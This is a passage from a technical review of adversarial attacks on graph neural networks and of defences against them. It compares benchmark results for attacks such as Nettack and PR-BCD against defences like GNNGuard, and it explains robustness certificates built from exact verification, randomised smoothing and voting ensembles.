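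The researchers tuned each model separately for every data split and chose the settings with the best validation performance on clean data. They tuned the surrogate models the same way. The paper reports 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were for tuning. The tuning figure is slightly too high, since the itemised runs add up to 340,350, but tuning still accounts for about three quarters of the total. Tuning effort was uneven, with the number of available combinations of settings ranging from six for Jaccard-GCN and 48 for GNNGuard to 2,187 for a GCN and 4,374 for GRAND.

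The abstract mentions eight defences, but the main text and tables have nine. Jaccard-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RUNG and RobustGCN (called RGCN earlier) appeared in the re-tests above, and Hou and colleagues analysed ElasticGNN among other models. The other three are GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns; GCORN, which constrains the weight matrices so that small changes in the input cannot grow too much; and NoisyGNN, which adds random noise inside the model. The "seven attacks" are six published ones and the naive baseline.

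### The choice of targets

Well-connected nodes were hard to attack even without a defence. In the poisoning tests on the three citation networks, the attacks flipped the predictions for only 5% to 28% of the targets with the most edges, averaged over four undefended models. The table shows that evasion attacks also succeeded less often on targets with more edges. It gives the average percentage of targets misclassified after attacks with Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD on the same four models.

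| Edges at the target | Cora | Citeseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The rise at twelve edges on Cora is probably chance, as the standard deviation there is 41 points.

Most earlier papers chose targets by margin and at random. Ngo and colleagues also included the nodes with the most and the fewest edges, and their rates were 9.8 points lower on average than with the earlier approach. The difference was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed, where it reached 26 for PR-BCD against a GCN. They conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate the strength of attacks and the fragility of GNNs.

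This conclusion depends partly on how one counts the budget. Adding one edge doubles the neighbourhood of a node with a single edge but enlarges that of a node with fifty by only 2%. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget as a percentage of the target's degree, which gives an attacker more changes at a well-connected node. A fixed number of edges is better if each false payment costs the fraudster about the same, while a percentage is better for comparing how sensitive models are to a given share of bad edges.

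The high rates for nodes with few edges also need careful interpretation, because five changes can replace such a node's whole neighbourhood and may change its correct class.

Neither way of choosing targets gives the failure rate for a typical node, since both deliberately include extreme cases. A bank could estimate that rate from a random sample of its accounts. It would still want separate figures for accounts with few edges, because new accounts usually have few and a fraudster can open as many new accounts as the bank allows.

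### Tuning the model under attack

The choice of settings changed the results by an average of 5.2 points, up or down. That is nearly as large as the gap of about six points between the strongest and weakest optimised attacks on a GCN on Cora with one edge. If a paper reports that a new attack is three points stronger than an old one, the difference may therefore come from the victim model's settings.

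Some differences were much larger. When SGA poisoned Cora or Citeseer, it flipped the predictions for about 15 percentage points more of the targets on a tuned GIN, a common GNN that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, than on a GIN with fixed settings. On Pubmed, tuning often made attacks less successful. Nettack with a budget of five edges flipped about 18 points fewer of the targets on a tuned GraphSAGE, another common GNN, than on an untuned one. The text gives a range of −16.4 to 19.1 points for all these effects, but the detailed results range from −18.5 to 20.8.

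Tuning for clean accuracy can thus make a model more or less robust, and there seems to be no rule for predicting which. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead tuned the defences for robustness, which shows what a defence can achieve if its operator cares about attacks. The procedure of Ngo and colleagues is closer to what happens when a developer picks the most accurate model.

### Attacks that work on one network and fail on another

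On the citation networks, Nettack was the strongest attack overall, with the highest evasion rate in 36 of 48 comparisons on undefended models at budgets of two to five edges. PR-BCD, which uses a GCN surrogate, often beat Nettack against a GCN but did less well against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA (a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours). A ranking based only on GCNs would therefore favour attacks with a GCN surrogate.

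On the heterophilic networks, Nettack was among the weakest attacks. On Squirrel, with a budget of one edge, it flipped a GCN's predictions for 1.9% of the targets, while PR-BCD flipped 69.9% and FGA 62.4%. A test with Nettack alone would have made that GCN look almost immune. The naive attack flipped 24.9%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

For undefended models, changing one edge did more damage on the heterophilic networks (an average rate of 34.0%) than on the citation networks (27.8%). With five changed edges, the order reversed, with average rates of 46.9% on the heterophilic networks and 52.2% on the citation networks. A benchmark that reported only one budget could therefore support either ranking, depending on the budget chosen.

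### Results for the nine defences

The table gives the average percentage of targets that the seven attacks flipped with one edge after training. Lower is better. The GCN row gives the same average for an undefended GCN. A dash marks an implementation error or a model that exceeded the 120-hour time limit.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
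| GCN | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 19.5 | – | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 57.4 | 45.9 |
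| RobustGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

GNNGuard was by far the best defence on the citation networks. Even with five edges per target, the attacks flipped only 17.6% of its predictions on average. RobustGCN was no better than a GCN on Cora and Pubmed, and NoisyGNN was clearly worse than a GCN on both heterophilic networks.

NoisyGNN is probably less robust on Pubmed than its average result suggests. FGA and PGD had a success rate of zero against it at every budget, before and after retraining, while Nettack flipped 60.5% of the targets with five edges. On an undefended GCN, FGA and PGD each flipped about a third of the targets with a single edge. The zeros suggest that these two attacks failed to run properly on NoisyGNN. Excluding the zeros would raise the average attack success rate against NoisyGNN on Pubmed from 16.1% to 22.5%.

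An appendix to the benchmark contains a claim that seems to rest on a misreading of the results, namely that GRAND, GCORN and RUNG deteriorate on networks with low homophily. The evidence cited is a fall from 18.6% to 1.5% for RUNG, but these are the attackers' success rates, so the fall means that fewer attacks worked. Consistent with this, the main text calls RUNG the best defence on heterophilic networks.

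A low rate also needs to be read alongside the model's clean accuracy, because a model that ignores the edges would do very well in this table.

RUNG's average rate on Chameleon was 1.3% for evasion and 12.3% for poisoning. Some of the difference may come from retraining, since a new model can misclassify a node that the old one got right even if the graph hasn't changed. Retraining each model on the unaltered graph and counting these changes would show how much of the 12.3% is due to the attack.

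### A naive attack that often wins

The naive attack, L¹D-RND, adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the best-connected node in the sample. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total feature values. With a budget of one edge, L¹D-RND took 0.2 seconds to attack 50 targets in Cora, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and almost three minutes for PR-BCD.

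This attack was the weakest of the seven on undefended models and citation networks. Against defended models, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings, but these settings cover only three of the nine defences, across three networks and five budgets. It came last in every comparison against Jaccard-GCN.

Most of its success was against GRAND, where it won 26 of 30 comparisons. With two poisoned edges on Cora, it made GRAND misclassify 64.0% of the targets, compared with 33.6% for Nettack. GRAND spreads features along several steps of edges, so a link to a hub may bring in features from many unrelated nodes. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are designed for optimised attacks and generalise poorly to simpler ones. In their experiments, adding edges to hubs without removing any was often more effective than the mixed attack.

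To check whether the two rules mattered, they also tried completely random changes. The naive attack beat these in 84% of the settings, by 5 points on average. Even random changes flipped 27.3% of GRAND's predictions on Cora with one edge.

The result reflects the weakness of the transferred attacks more than the strength of the naive one. An attacker who can test changes against the real model would never do worse than the naive attack, because they could include its edges among the candidates. If a defence stops Nettack but not a link to a random hub, Nettack's success rate gives a loose upper bound on the defence's robustness.

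### A perfect score without a graph

Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard appeared perfectly robust on Chameleon because it had deleted all the edges. None of the attacks flipped any of its predictions at any budget.

GNNGuard filters out links between dissimilar neighbours, which removes few genuine links from a citation network. In Chameleon, whose nodes are Wikipedia pages, linked pages tend to differ, so the filter deletes every genuine link as a suspected attack. The model then classifies each page from its own features, as an MLP does. An attacker can't change the prediction by adding or removing links, because GNNGuard deletes any added link and has already deleted the genuine ones.

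An operator who wants this kind of robustness can get it more easily by training an MLP. The misclassification rate alone can't reveal the problem, but counting the edges that remain after the defence filters the graph can, as can comparing the model's clean accuracy with an MLP's.

The figures for GNNGuard on Squirrel are also suspicious. Five of the seven attacks flipped 35.7% of the targets by altering one edge and almost the same share by altering five edges, in both the evasion and the poisoning tests. Nettack stayed at 18.8% throughout. Damage from the attacks should rise with the number of altered edges, so something else probably caused the model's predictions to change between the selection of the targets and the test.

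These results also weaken the benchmark's claim that defences work better on heterophilic networks. The averages behind it include GNNGuard's zeros on Chameleon. They may also include results from other models that withstand edge changes only because they make little use of edges.

### Two verdicts on GNNGuard

The two large re-tests seem to contradict each other. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilic networks by a wide margin. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' study, which used similar citation networks, GNNGuard had no consistent advantage over an undefended GCN.

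The two studies differ mainly in what the attacker knew. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked GNNGuard itself, whereas Ngo and colleagues computed almost all attacks on an undefended surrogate and then applied the altered graphs to GNNGuard. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed to get around a particular defence because, they say, neither side knows in practice what the other is using.

GNNGuard discards many of the edges that an attack on a plain GCN adds, so it does very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who does can add edges that pass its filter or delete genuine edges, which filtering can't restore.

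The benchmark's own results are evidence that the transferred attacks missed GNNGuard's weaknesses. On Pubmed, one random change flipped 7.2% of the targets, while one edge chosen by Nettack flipped only 2.9%. The results varied by several points between runs, but an optimised attack should flip far more targets than random changes do. Nettack's optimisation may have favoured the same edges that GNNGuard discards.

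Ngo and colleagues ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD on two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. They did not include GNNGuard, so the result doesn't show whether an adaptive attack would be stronger than a transferred one against it. The comparison itself is also doubtful. With two edges on Cora, the adaptive attack flipped 49.3% of RobustGCN's predictions, while the transferred attack flipped 58.0%. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the transferred edges, so the weaker result means that the adaptive search was not working well.

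The studies also differ in their budgets and tuning, but the difference in the attacker's knowledge is enough to explain why GNNGuard can be excellent in one study and ordinary in the other. The benchmark estimates how often standard tools succeed when the attacker hasn't studied the defence, while the adaptive tests estimate how much damage an attacker can do after studying it.

The low rates should reassure a bank about fraudsters who download a published attack and run it once, but they offer little reassurance about a fraudster who guesses that the bank filters out dissimilar accounts. That guess takes no inside information, because GNNGuard, a filter of this kind, has been public since 2020.

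### Few results on larger graphs

The arXiv network has 169,343 nodes, which Ngo and colleagues call small by industry standards. Even so, only the naive attack, PR-BCD and SGA finished within 120 hours, and only against a GCN and a GraphSAGE. These results include no defences. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target for a single edge, so one round of 50 targets would have taken more than 17 hours. SGA needed about half a second per target after training its surrogate.

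The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified in the evasion tests. All figures come from a single data split.

| Model | Attack | 1 edge | 3 edges | 5 edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | Naive | 16.0 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| GCN | PR-BCD | 23.3 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GCN | SGA | 36.7 | 56.0 | 58.7 |
| GraphSAGE | Naive | 16.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| GraphSAGE | PR-BCD | 20.7 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| GraphSAGE | SGA | 40.7 | 63.3 | 71.3 |

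Ngo and colleagues found that SGA was the strongest attack throughout, and that the naive attack usually did more damage than PR-BCD against GraphSAGE. Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD far stronger than SGA on the same network, but they ran PR-BCD on the model under attack, whereas Ngo and colleagues ran it on a surrogate. The targets and budgets also differed, but PR-BCD seems to lose much of its strength when the attacker can't use the real model, so both rankings can be right for the kind of attacker each study tested.

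Some defences are also too slow for poisoning tests, which retrain the model for every target. Training RUNG once on Pubmed took over an hour on average, so testing 50 targets would take more than two days per training run and budget. GCORN took even longer to train, while GNNGuard took about four seconds.

### Random damage and graph foundation models

Pretrained graph models are largely missing from the comparisons so far. Developers train them once on several graphs and adapt them to new ones. The most ambitious, called graph foundation models, are meant to work across many domains and tasks. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these with seven older methods on 25 text-attributed graphs. Its benchmark, GRL-Safety, covers five kinds of problem, including unfamiliar data and rare classes, and gives separate results for each.

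The part closest to adversarial robustness measures the effect of random damage. Guo and colleagues added noise to the node features in one test and deleted each edge with a fixed probability, up to 50%, in another. The table shows how many points of accuracy some of the methods lost at the strongest setting, averaged over four networks. GAT is the graph attention network described earlier, and the last three methods are graph foundation models.

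| Method | Noisy features | Half of the edges deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWalk | not applicable | 9.6 |
| node2vec | not applicable | 9.8 |
| GAT | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| UniGraph2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GIT | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| OFA | 12.0 | 5.9 |

DeepWalk and node2vec use only the edges, so missing edges hurt them most. The foundation models had no general advantage over a GAT trained on a single network. Among them, UniGraph2 was more robust to missing edges than to noisy features, while the reverse was true of LLaGA, which connects a graph to a language model. Guo and colleagues conclude that operators should choose a model based on the kind of damage they expect.

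The same benchmark shows that nodes with few edges are difficult even without an attack. Among models trained on well-connected nodes and tested on poorly connected ones, GraphMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden features, lost the least accuracy, but even it lost 6.75 points.

Guo and colleagues leave adaptive attacks out of GRL-Safety, and its noise tests cannot replace them. The GAT lost only 1.5 points when half the edges were removed at random, but the same architecture did very badly in the *EvA* experiments, where an attacker chose the changes. The noise tests are also no evidence that a graph foundation model will withstand an attacker just because it was trained on more data.

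### Features from language models

In a text-attributed graph, the features usually come from the text. The traditional method counts words, so two papers on the same subject may get different features if they use different terms. A language model produces a vector that captures more of the meaning, and a GNN can use this vector instead of the word counts.

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tests whether such features make GNNs more robust. It combines eight ways of producing features with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), which gives 24 models. The eight ways fall into three groups:

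- A large language model writes an explanation of each text, and a smaller one turns the text and the explanation into a vector. TAPE does this with GPT-3.5 and DeBERTa.
- A large language model such as LLaMA produces the vector directly.
- A smaller language model does so after further training on the texts. SimTeG uses a model called E5-Large.

The researchers trained these models on altered graphs and compared them with GNNs that used a traditional text encoding. They applied six attacks to the edges, three targeted and three global, and three to the texts, which introduced typing errors, replaced words or rewrote sentences. The attacker saw the whole graph, all the texts and some of the labels, but not the model. The text attacks came after the language model had been trained. They made it produce misleading vectors, from which the GNN then learned.

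The models with language-model features were significantly more accurate under attack than the baseline and lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy. This held for attacks on edges and on texts, most clearly when the attacker made many changes. Altering both edges and texts did more damage than altering either alone.

Language models may have an unfair advantage on old benchmarks. Cora and Pubmed have been online for many years, so a language model's training data may include their papers and subject labels. Its vectors could then encode those labels, and the GNN would stay accurate however much the attacker changed the edges. This apparent robustness would not extend to papers outside the training data.

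To test for memorization, the researchers included Tape-arxiv23, a network released after many of the language models. If memorization explained the advantage, the advantage should largely disappear on this network. They found no systematic link between possible leakage and the gain in robustness, and attributed the gain mainly to the way the language models and GNNs work together. Newer language models have probably been trained on papers from 2023 as well, so repeating the experiment with them would require more recent texts.

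The researchers also found that the language models' vectors contain more information about the labels and the graph than the traditional ones do. This fits what Gosch and colleagues found on synthetic graphs, where a few changed edges rarely altered the correct class if the features were informative. A model that can nearly identify a paper's subject from its abstract has less need to rely on a strange citation. But an MLP would also benefit from these features, so a test would have to compare the GNN with that MLP to show that the GNN itself has become more robust.

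The evidence for language-model features comes from attacks made without knowing which features the operator uses, so it has the same limitation as GNNGuard's good results. Edges that mislead a surrogate using word counts may do little to a GNN using very different vectors. An attacker who knows the language model could choose edges and write texts to exploit those vectors. The researchers also propose a defence that uses the vectors to clean the graph, and in some cases a model was more accurate on the cleaned graph than on the original. Mujkanovic and colleagues showed how an attacker can get past a filter based on word overlap, and the new defence needs the same kind of test, with false edges chosen to look plausible based on the vectors.

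The experiments cover only node classification. According to the paper, the results should carry over to link prediction and graph classification because all three tasks rely on combining neighbours' vectors. That is reasonable, but a link predictor has to assess the same edges that the attacker is faking, and molecule classifiers often have no text to use.

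## Mathematical guarantees

SVD-GCN looked robust until Mujkanovic and colleagues found an attack that worked. The same could happen to any defence supported only by failed attacks. A certificate is stronger evidence because its proof also holds against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### What a certificate covers

Every certificate applies to one prediction, one budget and certain kinds of change. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, express the kinds of change through a set F of "fragile" edges, the node pairs that the attacker may alter. If E is the original set of edges, an altered set Ê is permitted when

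$$E \setminus F \subseteq \hat{E} \subseteq E \cup F \qquad\text{and}\qquad |E \setminus \hat{E}| + |\hat{E} \setminus E| \le \Delta$$

The first condition keeps all changes inside F, and the second limits their number. Further conditions can cap the number of changes at each node and the range of each feature. If F contains only existing edges, the attacker can delete edges but not add any.

Whether a prediction is certified can depend on the choice of F. For account P, the prediction "fraudulent" is certified against any number of deletions at P, but not against adding a single payment to S. A payment to an account with feature z changes P's mean to (1.2 + z)/4, so the prediction is certified against one addition only if F excludes every account with a feature of −1.2 or lower.

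The certified ratio is the share of test nodes whose predictions have a certificate at a given budget. It doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a model that labels every account "legitimate" has a certified ratio of 100%. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified, which makes it a lower bound on adversarial accuracy.

### Convex relaxation

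To certify a prediction, a verifier needs its smallest margin on any permitted graph. This minimum is hard to compute because each edge is either present or absent, and because most GNNs use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Convex relaxation makes the problem easier by allowing more possibilities than really exist. An edge may have any weight between 0 and 1. If the input y of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h may be any number with

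$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge y, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}$$

The relaxation still includes every real possibility, so the relaxed minimum can't be higher than the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the prediction is certified. If it is negative, the test is inconclusive, because the minimum may come from a graph or a ReLU output that can't occur.

For example, suppose y lies between −1 and 1. One ReLU takes y and outputs a, and another takes −y and outputs b. Then a − b always equals y, so a margin of 0.3 + y − a + b is always 0.3 and the prediction never changes. But the relaxed problem also allows y = 0, a = 0.5 and b = 0, which gives a margin of −0.2, so the verifier can't certify the prediction.

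Early certificates of this type covered either edges or features but not both, and worked only for a small class of models, according to Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes a related approach that follows a set of possible inputs through the network and certifies a prediction if every output in the resulting set gives the same class. The test cases include power grids, where measurements may be slightly wrong. The paper's robustness test for whole graphs lets the features vary but keeps the connections fixed, so the result wouldn't cover a false edge.

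### Exact verification

An exact verifier never returns "inconclusive" if it has enough time. Liu and colleagues turn the question into a list of constraints and use a solver to check whether they can all be satisfied at once. Each fragile edge gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker flips it, and at most Δ of these variables can be yes. Further constraints compute each layer of the GNN from the altered graph. The last one requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted class. If the constraints have no solution, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solution gives the operator a specific attack, an altered graph on which the prediction fails or ties with another class.

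Earlier exact verifiers handled only GNNs that add up neighbours' vectors. Taking the mean is harder because the number of neighbours depends on the attacker's choices, so the constraints contain a product of two unknowns. GNNev, a verifier by Liu and colleagues, supports sums, means and maxima. It starts with the last layer and lets the values from earlier layers vary within bounds. If this looser problem has no solution, the proof is finished. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and continues from the solver's earlier work.

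The size of the problem limits the method. If N nodes are close enough to affect the target and the lengths of the vectors in all layers add up to D, the constraints can involve 5N²D numerical variables and N² yes-or-no variables. With 100 such nodes and D = 50, that is 2.5 million numerical variables and 10,000 yes-or-no variables. Deletions can't bring in new nodes, but if the attacker may connect any two accounts, every account in the bank could affect the target. Additions are therefore practical only if F is fairly small, for instance if it contains only the accounts that a suspect could plausibly pay.

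GNNev was tested on two fraud datasets from Amazon and Yelp, citation networks, and molecules. It outperformed SCIP-MPNN, an earlier exact verifier restricted to sums and deletions, on node classification and was competitive with it on graph classification.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the GNN at all. It certifies the majority vote over many random variations of the graph. If f is the original model and φ(G) a random variation of the graph G, the smoothed model is

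$$g(G) = \arg\max_{y} \; \Pr\big(f(\phi(G)) = y\big)$$

Suppose the noise flips each possible edge with probability 0.1, and "fraudulent" wins at least 95% of the votes for P. An attacker then flips the possible edge between one pair of nodes. Before the attack, 90% of the random graphs have this pair in its original state. Afterwards, only the 10% in which the noise reverses the attacker's flip do. The table shows how common each type of random graph is before and after the attack.

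| Attacker's flips | Altered pairs in their original state | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Nobody knows which random graphs produced the 95%, so the proof assumes the worst, namely that they are the ones that become rarest after the attack. With one flip, they are all the graphs with the pair in its original state (0.90) and half of the others (0.05 out of 0.10). After the attack, "fraudulent" still has a share of at least

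$$0.1 + \frac{0.05}{0.1} \times 0.9 = 0.55$$

This is a majority, so the prediction is certified against one flip. With two flips, the worst case uses all of the 0.81 and 0.14 of the 0.18. The guaranteed share falls to 0.01 + 0.14 = 0.15, which is not a majority, so the prediction is not certified against two flips. The real share may be much higher, because the calculation covers the worst case among all models with the same vote.

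Certifying two flips would require a vote of about 99.4%. The vote is estimated from a sample, so the calculation needs a lower confidence bound on it. With 10,000 random graphs and a permitted error probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote gives a bound of only about 99.93%, which is just too low to certify three flips. Unlike a certificate from an exact verifier, this one holds only with the chosen confidence, here 99.9%.

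Bojchevski and colleagues made the calculation fast by grouping random graphs as in the table. There are r + 1 groups for r flips, however large the network is. Most of the computation is running the model thousands of times.

### Separate noise for additions and deletions

A flip probability of 0.1 is unusable on a citation network like Cora. With 2,708 nodes, the noise would add about 366,000 false edges to some 5,000 real ones, giving each paper around 270 false neighbours and about four real ones. Even a probability of 0.01 would give each node in Cora ML about 28 false neighbours, compared with an average of six real ones. A GNN can't learn much from such graphs, but at a lower probability the method would certify almost nothing.

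Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for deleting an existing edge (p₋) and adding an absent one (p₊). With p₊ = 0.001, Cora would gain about 3,700 false edges instead of 366,000. The deletion probability p₋ can be large because there are few real edges to delete.

In the simplest case, the noise only deletes edges, with p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0. If an attacker adds r edges, the noise removes all of them with probability 0.8^r, and the remaining graph then has the same distribution as the noisy graphs before the attack. A class that had 95% of the vote therefore keeps at least 0.95 × 0.8^r. This bound is 61% after two additions and 49%, below a majority, after three, so the prediction is certified against up to two added edges.

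If the attacker deletes r edges instead, the noise would have deleted the same edges anyway with probability 0.8^r. In the worst case, the 5% of votes for other classes all came from random graphs in which the noise deleted those edges. The predicted class is therefore guaranteed a 1 − 0.05/0.8^r share of the votes, which is still 53% after ten deletions. The same vote certifies ten deletions but only two additions, so reporting a single "certified radius" would hide a large difference.

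The drawback is that the model receives very little of the graph. An account with five payments keeps only one on average. Certifying many additions usually also requires a larger p₊, so that the attacker's edges are hard to distinguish from the random ones, and this brings back the problem of false edges.

### The smoothed model and the original one

A smoothing certificate applies only to the majority vote, so the original model may still change its prediction after a single added edge. In the example with p₋ = 0.8, the random graphs practically never include the unaltered graph, because the noise would have to leave all of its thousands of edges in place. The original model could therefore give any answer on the unaltered graph without affecting the vote.

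An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the vote for real decisions and accept its running time and errors. If a bank certifies the smoothed model but deploys the original because it is faster or more accurate, the guarantee doesn't apply. Exact verification and convex relaxation don't have this drawback, since they analyse the deployed model itself.

### Certified accuracy and its price

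In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to recover the accuracy lost to the noise. Before passing each noisy graph to the GNN, their method removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adds edges between similar ones. The strongest version, SimAug, learns which features matter for similarity. This rewiring counts as part of the base model, so the usual certificate still applies.

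The experiments are inductive and use 50 labelled nodes per class and 10,000 random graphs. The table gives the percentage of test nodes with correct and certified predictions from a GCN, first with plain smoothing and then with SimAug. The noise is p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0 for deletions, and p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.2 for additions. The budget applies to each prediction separately, and the column for zero changes gives clean accuracy.

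| Network | Attacker's changes | Smoothing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora ML | deletions | plain | 78.1 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 48.8 |
| Cora ML | deletions | SimAug | 79.3 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 61.4 |
| Cora ML | additions | plain | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Cora ML | additions | SimAug | 75.0 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| Citeseer | deletions | plain | 70.0 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 51.7 |
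| Citeseer | deletions | SimAug | 73.8 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 60.8 |
| Citeseer | additions | plain | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Citeseer | additions | SimAug | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.9 |

Plain smoothing on Cora ML certified 62% of the correct predictions against 20 deletions. SimAug raised this to 77% without reducing clean accuracy.

In the results for additions, the noise adds nearly 800,000 false edges to Cora ML, and plain smoothing becomes useless. Its accuracy stays at 14% for every budget, which suggests that the model gives nearly all nodes the same class. If so, its certified ratio would be close to 100%. The 409.3% gain in certified accuracy on Cora ML reported in the abstract is relative to this baseline.

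SimAug's figures for additions hardly fall with the budget either, which suggests that its predictions depend little on the original edges. In the noisy Cora ML graphs, only 17% of edges join nodes of the same class. Rewiring raises this share to 92%, above the 85% in the real network, so it has largely built a new graph from the features. An MLP, which doesn't use the graph, was 74.0% accurate on Cora ML and 70.4% on Citeseer in a different experiment with more training labels. It is therefore unclear whether SimAug, at 71.2% and 70.9% with 20 additions, improves on an MLP.

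AuditVotes can also filter the votes by discarding random graphs on which the GNN has low confidence. Lai and colleagues state a theorem that the usual certificate remains valid with any filter that looks only at the random graph, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose the noise flips each pair with a probability of 0.1, and the model outputs "fraudulent" exactly when one particular pair is in its original state. The filter keeps every random graph classified as "fraudulent" but only 40% of the others, chosen by an unrelated part of the graph. "Fraudulent" then has 0.90/0.94, or 96%, of the remaining votes, enough for a certificate against one flip. But if the attacker flips that pair, the share drops to 0.10/0.46, or 22%. The proof doesn't account for the filter changing which random graphs count. A confidence filter may never fail this badly, but the theorem's condition doesn't exclude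 one that does, so the unfiltered results in the table are more reliable.

Lai and colleagues also applied the rewiring to GNNCert, which replaces random noise with fixed groups of edges. It sorts the edges into 20 groups, classifies each node once per group and takes the majority vote. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. On Cora ML, the rewired version had a clean accuracy of 77.0% and a certified accuracy of 74.2% against any seven additions or deletions. Without rewiring, the figures were 68.3% and 65.1%. The certificate has no sampling error, and classification took less than a tenth of a second instead of a minute or more. However, certified accuracy fell to 6.9% at ten changes, because changing ten of the 20 votes can undo even a unanimous result.

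A similar method works on much larger graphs. On Amazon2M, a network of 2.4 million products, the method with 100 groups and rewiring had 84.8% clean accuracy and 83.6% certified accuracy against 30 changed edges. Lai and colleagues compare this only with the version without rewiring, which was about half a percentage point lower on both measures.

Some of the robustness certified at large budgets could be over-robustness, because twenty new citations would outnumber the existing neighbours of most nodes in Cora ML.

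### Voting over parts of the training data

The same kind of vote can protect against poisoning if each voter learns from a different part of the training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* adapts this method from image classification. A fixed rule assigns each edge to one of k parts, and a separate GNN trains on each part. One false edge can affect only one GNN, which can move at most one vote from the leading class to the runner-up and so reduce the lead by two. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result withstands

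$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, with n₂ counted one higher if the runner-up would win a tie. If 62 GNNs consider P fraudulent and 38 don't, for example, the attacker needs at least 12 changes. Labels can be divided among the GNNs in the same way.

The proof depends on how edges are assigned to parts. If adding one edge could move other edges to different parts, it could affect many GNNs at once. The paper therefore computes each edge's part from the features of the two nodes it joins. Training must also be deterministic, so that a GNN whose data is unchanged casts the same vote.

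More voters allow a larger budget but leave less data for each voter. With 50,000 training images, 1,000 voters can certify an accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels. Cora ML has too few labels for this. Dividing 40% of its labels among 281 GNNs gives each one about four examples for seven classes. An ensemble of 80 GNNs had a clean accuracy of about 40%, compared with 79% for one GCN trained on all the data. Dividing the edges among more than about 30 GNNs made the ensemble less accurate than an MLP.

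The proposed solution, ST-GPA, lets each GNN create additional training data from its own part. To add labels, it spreads the known labels along the edges, then trains a GNN and uses its most confident predictions as further labels. To add edges, it trains a first GNN and links nodes that this GNN confidently assigns to the same class. The guarantee still holds because no information passes between the parts.

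On Cora ML, this restored clean accuracy to around 80% for certificates against changed labels, 76% against changed edges and 67% against both. The 76% is only about two points above an MLP's 74.0%. With the usual 800 parts, each GNN uses about ten of the network's 7,981 real edges, and it generated most of the other edges it uses. On the smaller networks, certificates against both labels and edges covered hardly any predictions, even at a budget of one.

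ST-GPA also relies on homophily. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. It would need different methods for a payment network where fraudsters mainly deal with their victims.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

In ordinary training, the effect of a changed label on the final weights is too complicated to calculate exactly. In an infinitely wide network it becomes much simpler, because each weight barely moves during training. The trained network then behaves like a weighted sum of similarities,

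$$f(v) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(v, i)$$

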